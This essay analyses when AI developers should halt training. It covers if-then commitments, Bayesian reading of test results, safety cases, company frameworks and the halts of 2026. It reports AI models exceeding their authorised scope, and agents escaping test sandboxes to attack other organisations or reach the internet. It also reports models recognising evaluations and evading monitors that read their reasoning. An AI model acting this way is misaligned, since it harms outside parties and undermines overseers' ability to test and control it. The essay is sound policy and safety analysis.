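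Still, the ability to stop training can be worth having even when the danger is much too low to justify stopping. In the worked example, disasters have an expected cost of 50, so a measure that costs 1 is worthwhile if it raises the chance of preventing a disaster by more than two percentage points. Someone who thinks training should continue until there are concrete signs of danger has a particular reason to support such measures, because those signs will be useless if nobody can act on them.

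## Warning signs as the trigger for stopping

Governments and companies that can halt training still have to agree on what counts as a sign of danger. If they wait for a bad result before deciding, the developer will have a strong financial incentive to favor a harmless explanation. People who think training should stop on evidence of danger therefore usually want developers to commit in advance. A developer names a danger and sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it promises stronger safeguards or a halt. It then tests for that ability during training and stops if the model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready.

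### If-then commitments

People call these promises if-then commitments. Karnofsky's paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), described them as an emerging way to prepare for AI's dangers without slowing new technology unnecessarily. Later that year, Karnofsky gave their general form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if necessary. People can support such a promise without agreeing on whether major dangers are close. Someone who expects no model to reach the threshold for 30 years gives up very little by promising to act when one does.

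The company in the first section, which worried about break-ins to computer networks, could make a commitment of this kind. It would describe the harm, such as a model that lets an unskilled criminal shut down a hospital's computers. It would choose the score on its network test at which this becomes realistic, perhaps 50 per cent, and list the protections it would need by then. Testers would examine a saved copy of the model every few weeks. If a copy reached that score before the protections were ready, training would stop until they were.

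The company also needs a margin, because the model keeps improving between tests. If its success rate rises by at most 10 points from one test to the next, stopping at 40 per cent guarantees that it never passes 50. But some abilities improve much faster, as GPT-3's arithmetic did, and the model could then jump past a 10-point margin between two tests without warning. So even a developer that rejects unpredictability as a ground for stopping has to forecast how much its model could improve between tests, or test very often.

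In an earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett suggested that a company whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities should pause some of its research and development and notify its competitors, which would pause related work too. The companies would study the capability, take precautions and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor or the law. Alaga and Schuett thought it promising, but warned that an agreement among competitors to stop work might violate antitrust law.

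Companies took up the weaker parts of these ideas first. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published fairly detailed frameworks by the time Karnofsky's paper appeared. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' life (*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, 2025). Many of the resulting thresholds govern release more than training. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and only a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

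In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models advanced beyond its ability to protect them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an exchange between Amodei and the critic Nathan Calvin, who says the policy's third version abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

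Being able to revise a threshold is useful, since one written years ago may turn out to measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for two dangers, automated AI research and new biological or chemical weapons. But an if-then commitment is attractive mainly because it fixes the response before the developer knows how much it would lose by stopping. If the developer can revise the commitment on its own at any time, outsiders have much less reason to rely on it.

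### What may count as evidence

A sign of danger is strong if we would be much more likely to see it when the danger is real than when it isn't. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio:

*P*(sign, if the model is dangerous) / *P*(sign, if the model is safe)

A warning sign with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the probability of danger unchanged, and one with a ratio of 12 multiplies the odds of danger by 12. By this measure, theoretical arguments are usually the weakest evidence, followed in increasing strength by laboratory demonstrations, near misses and actual harm.

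Intelligent people can construct a theoretical argument for the danger of almost anything, as the letter about polywater illustrated, so such an argument is about as likely to exist whether or not the danger is real. It becomes stronger evidence when it holds up under serious criticism or when a prediction based on it comes true. Scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to take measurements. Someone who ignored all theoretical arguments would have had no reason to take them.

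A laboratory demonstration proves that something is possible under conditions the researchers chose. The emergent misalignment experiments are one example. In another, according to Forkast, tests by the UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could attack software suppliers in simulated environments. The usual doubt is whether the model would do the same outside the laboratory, where conditions are messier and defenders may respond.

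Near misses avoid much of this doubt because they involve real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

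Another case falls somewhere between a near miss and actual harm. The AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

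Serious harm is the most convincing evidence of danger, and the bar Aaronson set in 2023 was close to this. Unfortunately, the evidence that convinces the most people also tends to arrive last. For extinction, the strongest evidence would come too late to use, so anyone who wants evidence of that danger before stopping training has to accept a weaker kind.

Even a near miss is open to interpretation. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from this, and in its own September assessment it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, observe that AI safety researchers have largely treated that year's incidents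 as a crisis of alignment, and look for a middle ground between them and the cybersecurity community. The right response depends on where the main fault lay. If it was in the test environment, the developer should repair the environment. If it was in the model, better isolation would contain the problem without fixing it, and the case for interrupting the training that produced it is stronger.

### What a test result is worth

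Most of the signs a developer can hope to see before an accident are test results, and we can work out how much one should change its mind. Let *p* be the probability, before testing, that a model is dangerous. Let *s* be the share of dangerous models the test catches, and *f* the share of safe models that set it off by mistake. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is dangerous is

after an alarm: *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

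after a clean result: *p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

Suppose that 10 per cent of models like this one are dangerous, and that the test catches 60 per cent of dangerous models but gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe, so the test gives 60 true alarms and 45 false ones. The probability that a model is dangerous is therefore 60/105, or about 57 per cent, if it sets off an alarm. Of the 895 models with clean results, 40 are dangerous, so the probability after a clean result is 40/895, or about 4.5 per cent.

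| Share of dangerous models caught | Danger after a clean result | Danger after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 60% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 69% |

An alarm is informative even when the test is poor, because safe models seldom cause one. But a developer learns very little from a clean result on a poor test. If the test catches 20 per cent of dangerous models, for example, a clean result lowers the probability that the model is dangerous only from 10 to 8.6 per cent.

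Whether the developer should then continue depends on the stakes. If the harm from a catastrophe would be 20 times the model's value, the earlier rule allows training when the chance of catastrophe is below 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. A clean result on the 60 per cent test brings the chance just below this limit, but one on the 20 per cent test doesn't. If the harm would be 999 times the model's value, the test would have to catch more than 99.1 per cent of dangerous models before a clean result was enough. Under the evidence ground, the developer could continue in all these cases, since it has seen no sign of danger.

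The rule can also halt training on a safe model. If only 1 per cent of models are dangerous, an alarm on the 60 per cent test raises the probability that a model is dangerous to about 11 per cent, so nearly nine in ten alarms would be false. A developer that ran this test on 20 safe models would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Anyone who promises to halt on an alarm should expect occasional unnecessary halts, and should probably plan a quick second test before cancelling anything expensive.

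Repeating the test helps if the tests fail for different reasons. Two independent tests that each catch 60 per cent of dangerous models together miss 16 per cent of them, and a clean result on both lowers the probability that a model is dangerous to about 1.9 per cent. If the second test misses exactly the same models as the first, a second clean result leaves that probability at about 4.5 per cent. Many different tests could fail together if, for example, a model can tell when it is being tested.

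### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is probably being tested. It matters because developers use tests to predict how a model will behave outside them. Researchers had noticed it well before 2026. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often realised it was being tested and told researchers so.

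More capable models have shown more evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of it in 41.1 per cent of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length, according to Forkast. OpenAI's system card for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reported more such signs than before, as Mowshowitz noted in a November 2026 review. The card also reported that the new model was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Such evasion weakens one of the main ways to check whether a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being watched.

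Suppose the test in this calculation catches 60 per cent of the dangerous models that don't recognise it and none of those that do. If two thirds of dangerous models recognise the test, it catches only 20 per cent of them overall. The chance that a model is dangerous after a clean result is then 8.6 per cent instead of 4.5, and the developer can't tell from the result which figure applies.

Apollo's figure can't be used directly in this formula, though, because it is the share of samples with signs of awareness, and a model may recognise a test without behaving differently. Believing it is being tested can even make a model behave worse, as happened in the four incidents when Anthropic's models discounted signs that their surroundings were real. A model that breaks rules only because it thinks nothing is at stake could set off a false alarm in the laboratory, but it would still be dangerous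 if it mistook the outside world for a test.

A very good score can be hard to interpret. After AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed its intended scope when given a difficult or impossible task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra never did.

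That is a large improvement, but a model that scores zero may still fail sometimes. If a model fails in none of 100 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. This bound also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. OpenAI made a similar concession in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adding six days after publication that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should interpret such a result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

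### Outside reviews of the evidence

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the most detailed public check on how well a leading company's tests support its conclusions. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about the tests' sensitivity (*s* in the formula). METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment tests, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

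METR added that it would have been less confident if people hadn't already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. That is reasonable evidence, but a developer can collect it only after releasing the model, and only if somebody notices the incidents. An early version of the same model gained access to an outside system during a test in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't discover this until August. The discovery didn't contradict METR, which was writing about public use, but the episode is a good reason not to rely too heavily on a lack of known incidents.

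Anthropic's search shows how easily an incident can stay hidden. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. A fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan missed and that staff came across while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, closely reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found nothing else as severe. The larger search is fairly reassuring, but it took place seven months after the January incident.

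In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed for METR Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

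If reassurance rests mainly on models' limited capability, it will fade as they improve, even if every test still finds no problems. The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Thresholds can also be hard to apply. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. An if-then commitment is supposed to trigger a response automatically, which it can't do if well-informed people disagree about whether its condition has been met. In May, METR (2026)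 had found that an earlier Anthropic report gave inadequate support for its conclusion on the same danger.

METR had extensive access to private data for a related study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster, which is a fair safety concern. But the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR's judgement about evidence that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

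*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the problem is more basic than verification, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. When a model does well on alignment benchmarks, outsiders can't easily tell whether training has only taught it to game them. Companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish far more concrete evidence, partly so that rival companies can copy what works and other scientists can judge whether the evaluators are any good.

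### Whether policy should wait for evidence

When a government considers forcing developers to stop training, the dispute is about how much evidence it should have first. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, and insisted on an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues argued that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers commit heavily. *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in *Science* in 2025 by Bommasani and a larger group, develops this position and also considers how policy could help generate evidence.

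Supporters of this view argue that rules without a sound factual basis tend to burden everyone and may not reduce the danger, because nobody has established how the danger arises. A limit on the size of pre-training runs, for example, does not cover capability gains from reinforcement learning. The investor Martin Casado adds that regulators should first understand the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. If a criminal can do the same damage with ordinary software, halting a training run won't protect anybody from that damage.

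In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that the evidence arrives slowly and that the companies facing regulation produce much of it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers they notice, because a written record can lose them a lawsuit. Casper and colleagues also describe how tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to see a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

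They also found that the 2024 proposal didn't disclose the company ties of five of its seventeen signatories. A later note acknowledged unlisted affiliations without specifying them. Undisclosed interests are a good reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong. Bommasani and colleagues did call for monitoring and incident reports.

If a bad test result obliges a developer to stop, the developer has a financial reason not to look for one. A company that runs no tests finds no warning signs, so under the evidence ground it may keep training. One remedy is to treat a missing test as a warning sign, but then a developer would have to stop for lack of evidence, which the evidence ground rules out. The other is to make testing compulsory.

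Casper and colleagues recommend something close to compulsory testing. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. They concede that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing information at a fairly low cost. Their 15 proposals include registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

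A compulsory halt is clearly substantive. So the best-known critique of waiting for evidence doesn't support stopping training without any evidence, and its practical recommendations overlap with those of the people it criticises. The two sides disagree about how much proof to require before a costly measure, and who should have to supply it.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) calls the underlying problem the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary. But waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, and a sudden leap in capability could make some measures impossible.

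Part of the dilemma disappears if we stop looking for a single standard of proof. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000, and a measure costs *c* and prevents a share *e* of catastrophes. The measure is worth taking when

*p* > *c* / (1,000*e*)

Mandatory testing that costs 1 and prevents a tenth of catastrophes is worthwhile when the danger is above 1 per cent. A halt that costs 100 and prevents 80 per cent of them is worthwhile only above 12.5 per cent. A government should therefore require tests but not a halt at the original danger of 10 per cent. An alarm on either test would justify a halt, because it raises the danger to 57 per cent on the 60 per cent test and 31 per cent on the poor test. The rest of the dilemma remains, because a danger that appears suddenly may leave no time to halt training between the alarm and the harm.

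### Warnings that did not come true

People who ask for strong evidence often point out that earlier warnings were wrong. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for months in 2019 because it feared misuse, and the model now looks harmless. Each later generation brought new warnings, and most people carried on much as before.

Scott Alexander replies to this reasoning in *Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (2024). If a danger lies at some unknown point ahead, a careful person will start warning about it before that point. All the warnings except the last will look like false alarms, and people may have stopped listening by the time the danger arrives. We should therefore expect a run of failed warnings whether or not the danger is real.

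An example shows how much the failures should count. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a danger point exists and that, if it does, it is equally likely to come at any of the next ten generations of models. At the start, the chance that the next generation is the dangerous one is 5 per cent. After five safe generations, the probability that a danger point exists has fallen to 33 per cent, which partly supports the sceptics. But the chance that the next generation is the dangerous one has risen to 6.7 per cent, because the danger point, if it exists, must come at one of the five remaining generations.

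The result depends on assuming that the danger point comes within ten generations if it comes at all. If each generation instead had the same unknown, independent chance of being dangerous, every safe generation would make the next one look safer, but only slightly. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. If every flight had a one in 20 chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would still happen 63 per cent of the time.

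Alexander's argument is a better defence of careful warnings than of confident ones. If the risks are independent, someone who gave each of three models a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster should have expected a 73 per cent chance that all three would turn out safe. Someone who gave each model a 90 per cent chance of causing a disaster should have put the chance of that result at one in 1,000. After three safe models, people would be right to trust the second person's next warning much less.

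## Stopping when danger cannot be ruled out, and the halts of 2026

If a developer has to stop training only when there are signs of danger, it can avoid delays by not looking for them. That doesn't work if it has to stop whenever danger can't be ruled out, because a developer that hasn't tested its model can't show that the model is safe.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose that the defensible estimates of the chance that a model will do serious harm run from *p*₁ to *p*₂, and that people are willing to tolerate a chance of *t*. Roughly, the two rules are:

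Evidence ground: stop only if *p*₁ > *t*

Rule-out ground: stop unless *p*₂ < *t*

If people tolerate a 1 per cent chance, both rules let a run continue when the estimates range from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, and both stop it when they range from 3 to 8 per cent. The rules disagree when the estimates range from 0.2 to 6 per cent, because the evidence then shows neither that the danger is too high nor that it is low enough. The decision then depends on who bears the burden of proof.

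The unpredictability ground depends on how well the developer can forecast the model's abilities, not on either comparison. Those forecasts can be poor even when the highest estimate of harm is far below *t*.

The rules also differ in how a stop ends. A developer that stopped because it couldn't forecast may resume once it can, even if the new forecast is alarming. One that stopped because it couldn't rule out break-ins to computer networks has to show that the finished model won't be capable of them, or build protections that would contain the model.

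No developer can reduce *p*₂ to zero, so a rule that tolerated no danger would forbid every run. Somebody has to choose *t* and decide whose estimates count as defensible.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic applied a rule of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Ordinary protections were enough only if Anthropic was confident that a model was well below the threshold.

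Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the line, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had been able to for every earlier model. It therefore released Opus 4 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, which included filters to block help with such weapons and tighter security around the model's weights. In the same assessment, Anthropic ruled out the need for the next level of protection, so a developer could meet the standard of ruling out danger.

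Anthropic had not found that the model was dangerous, so a rule requiring evidence of danger would not have called for the stricter protections. Anthropic did not stop anything, because it had already prepared those protections and applying them dealt with the danger it couldn't rule out. If they had not been ready, the same test results would have been a reason to wait.

### Which companies promise to halt

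By late 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks for managing severe risks. METR compared them that December in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that eight included conditions for halting development. The other four were from Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI, though Naver and Amazon promised to hold back a finished model in some circumstances.

| Company | What triggers a halt in development |
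|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model in pre-training matches one that needs Level 3 security, and that security isn't in place |
| OpenAI | A model reaches a "Critical" threshold before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | No explicit trigger, but conditions under which the risk of further development is acceptable |
| Magic | Benchmark scores pass a set level before tests for dangerous capabilities are ready |
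| Meta | A model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk |
| G42 | The company can't achieve the level of security the model needs |
| Microsoft | The company identifies a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate |
| NVIDIA | "When necessary" |

None of these companies promised to stop if it couldn't forecast what a model could do. Most of the triggers combine a dangerous ability with a missing protection, so they require evidence of the ability but not of harm or misbehaviour.

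Magic's promise comes closest to stopping out of ignorance, because a missing test is enough to trigger it. But it applies only to models that have passed a set score on a programming benchmark, which gives Magic some reason to think they might be dangerous. One of Meta's provisions also comes close to requiring a stop when danger cannot be ruled out. If a model appears to enable a catastrophic scenario, Meta will pause development while it investigates whether other barriers would prevent the catastrophe.

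These promises are weaker than the table suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often it wasn't clear who would make the final decision. The scores measure what companies put in writing, and a company could behave better or worse than that.

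Two of the low scores matter especially if developers must rule out danger. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, so none had properly set its own *t*. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, which leaves the problem of unlisted dangers unsolved.

The clearest statement of the burden of proof is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to proceed with development only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. If they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must act before going further. But signatories also define the risk tiers they use to make this judgement. California instead holds companies to their own documents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according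 to Stelling and colleagues. This may reward vagueness, since it is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to pause "as appropriate".

Anthropic's entry in the table is also out of date, because in February 2026 the company rolled back its promise to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### How a safety case rules out danger

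A developer can meet the burden of proof with a safety case. According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for frontier models usually rely on one of three kinds of argument: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

The company imagined in the first section could try each of these. If it narrowed its forecast for the network test to between 5 and 15 per cent, it might argue that the finished model would not be good enough at break-ins to do serious damage. If it couldn't narrow the forecast, it could argue that its isolated machines would contain even a model that succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Or it could argue that the model would not try to break into anything without permission, which would require good evidence about the model's behaviour when nobody is watching.

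The argument that a model is unable to cause serious harm is the easiest to support with tests, but it stops working as models improve. A safety case for a much stronger model will have to rely on safeguards or on the model's behaviour, and METR's October review of Anthropic found less reason for confidence in those.

### The dispute over safety cases

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published Alek Westover's *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, which argued against using safety cases to control the speed of AI development. Under the scheme it describes, before deploying a model, a company must argue convincingly that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company must halt development until it has answered their concerns.

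One of Westover's two main objections is that the scheme would block only dangerous deployments, though companies create other dangers too. Someone might steal a company's research and use it to build a harmful model, even if the company never built one itself. The scheme may also stop companies too late. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. This is unwise even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, because the brakes may work less well than expected.

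On this view, a promise to stop later also makes international agreement harder. Other countries have little reason to believe the promise, and once the company does stop, they may have too little time left to negotiate. A company that accepts a costly slowdown now gives better evidence that it is serious.

This objection is strong against a rule that applies only to deployment, but a broader rule avoids part of it. Amodei's legislative proposals, which Lifland quotes, would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally. A company with poor security might then fail the assessment before it had built anything worth stealing. The rule would still apply to one model at a time, so it could miss the danger of research ideas not tied to a particular model.

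Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to make judgements without settled principles while companies pressed them hard for permission to continue. Westover expects that auditors would approve dangerous models and companies would carry on much as before.

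This is the more serious problem, because it applies wherever in the process the safety case comes. But it doesn't refute the rule-out ground. If nobody can show that a dangerous model is safe, the rule, strictly applied, forbids building one. Westover predicts that people won't apply it strictly, which seems plausible when the applicant is worth hundreds of billions of dollars and the auditor can't point to an agreed standard. A badly defined standard can also be too restrictive. Westover lists, as a smaller concern, that safety cases might hold companies back for too long, which could delay benefits or let an adversary get ahead.

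### Limits that need no proof about a model

Westover would rather slow the whole industry with rules that don't depend on judging each model. One would cap the computing power companies use for AI research and development, perhaps at a tenth of its level at the end of 2026, or at zero. Another, a deployment lag, would stop companies from using a model for AI research until six months after it was made. A third would ban the use for AI research of any model made after January 2026. Westover presents these as stopgaps while companies improve their security and researchers develop a science of risk assessment, and hopes an international ban will follow.

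A lag makes researchers rely on older AI assistants. Suppose the length of task that the best models can do doubles every 4.8 months, as it does on the WeirdML benchmark. Under a six-month lag, the newest models could then handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as the models researchers were allowed to use could. The tasks would be about 1.5 times as long under a 90-day lag, and only about 7 per cent longer under a 14-day lag. The effect on research would also depend on many other things, including how much of the difference people could make up.

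An inspector would need to know when a company made a model and what it used the model for, or how much computing power went into research, but would not have to decide whether any model was dangerous. Companies might try to disguise research as something else, but they couldn't gain extra time with a clever argument about safety.

Westover justifies these limits with evidence about the industry as a whole rather than with AI's unpredictability, even though they apply to models that have shown no sign of danger. The essay cites the Hugging Face incident and embarrassing security failures as sufficient evidence that developing AI at full speed is unsafe. It also argues that the United States has time to slow down because it leads China by several months.

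There is still a good case for judging each model on its evidence. A uniform waiting period holds back a carefully tested model for as long as a recklessly developed one, then lets both proceed. Neither a waiting period nor a cap on computing power rewards a company for better safeguards, because the limits are the same whether or not it improves them. A company has a strong reason to isolate its machines properly if it can resume training as soon as it has done so.

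Westover accepts that risk assessment should influence how fast AI develops. The essay's ideal is a competent organisation that continually decides which research is worth doing, but Westover thinks nobody could agree on such an arrangement or write it into law.

Amodei's proposals combine the two approaches. Governments could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to help improve its successors. Lifland supports both measures, but wants a longer wait and prefers caps on research computing to blocking models at capability thresholds. He concedes that a government with the power to block models would have to make contested judgements, but thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

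### The three halts

All three halts in 2026 were voluntary. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

| Halt | Timing | What stopped | Stated reason | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two-week pause, announced on 18 August, with some work on hold for longer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, the largest planned run, and less secure work on Astra | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that Astra might reach a critical level of hacking ability | Stronger isolation and monitoring, and for the largest run more evidence of alignment |
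| OpenAI, September | Announced in late September, after an incident on the 20th | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | A model gained unauthorised internet access | A confirmed repair and further adversarial testing |
| Anthropic, November | November until at least January | Pre-training of its next model | Alignment and security below a new, higher standard | At least six weeks, to improve both |

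### OpenAI in August

The first halt began with the Hugging Face incident in July, when OpenAI models got out of a closed test and attacked another company's systems. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) noted that in the other incidents AI companies had recently disclosed, the models already had internet access, by design or by mistake.

OpenAI immediately suspended research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then decided which kinds of work could safely resume. At this stage OpenAI was acting on evidence of danger, because a serious incident had already happened.

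On 7 August, OpenAI then announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack, so the basis for this pause, unlike that for the company's previous step, was that OpenAI could not rule out danger.

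On 18 August OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Its statement described a pause that had already taken place, although ABC News reported it as a future one. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour. OpenAI's safety lead, Mia Glaese, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*).

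Holding back the largest run also fits the rule-out ground best, because OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead and didn't announce that the run had produced anything alarming. There was also some evidence of trouble, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent (Fortune, 2026). The halt as a whole therefore had mixed grounds, but unpredictability was not one of them. OpenAI said that its models' abilities were accelerating rapidly, but it gave this as a reason to strengthen its safeguards, and made better safeguards the condition for resuming.

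OpenAI built a small version of the same rule into its new monitoring. Automated detectors monitor the models during training and alert staff to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the staff can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even without proof that anything is wrong. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, but each pause can be short and affects only the suspicious activity.

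The Astra decision also shows the benefit of not waiting for proof. OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and 25 days later, on 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that further tests had convinced the company that Astra met that level. If the rule had required a confirmed finding, OpenAI could have continued work on Astra below the new security standard for most of August.

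By then the large run had restarted, on 28 August, under the new safety and security requirements. OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming the dangerous ability. Pausing over a possible danger and then going ahead with a release after confirming one is consistent with stopping when danger cannot be ruled out, if the safeguards had improved enough in between. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt at the Critical level only until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

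Whether they had improved enough is harder for outsiders to judge. OpenAI reported that in tests that tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. That is much better, but if real requests resembled those in the tests, Astra would fail to refuse about one in 12, and OpenAI would have to rely on other safeguards to stop them. OpenAI wrote the framework, ran most of the tests and decided that the result was good enough.

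### OpenAI in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be working offline during training bypassed the company's restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tried to defeat the system in further tests, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

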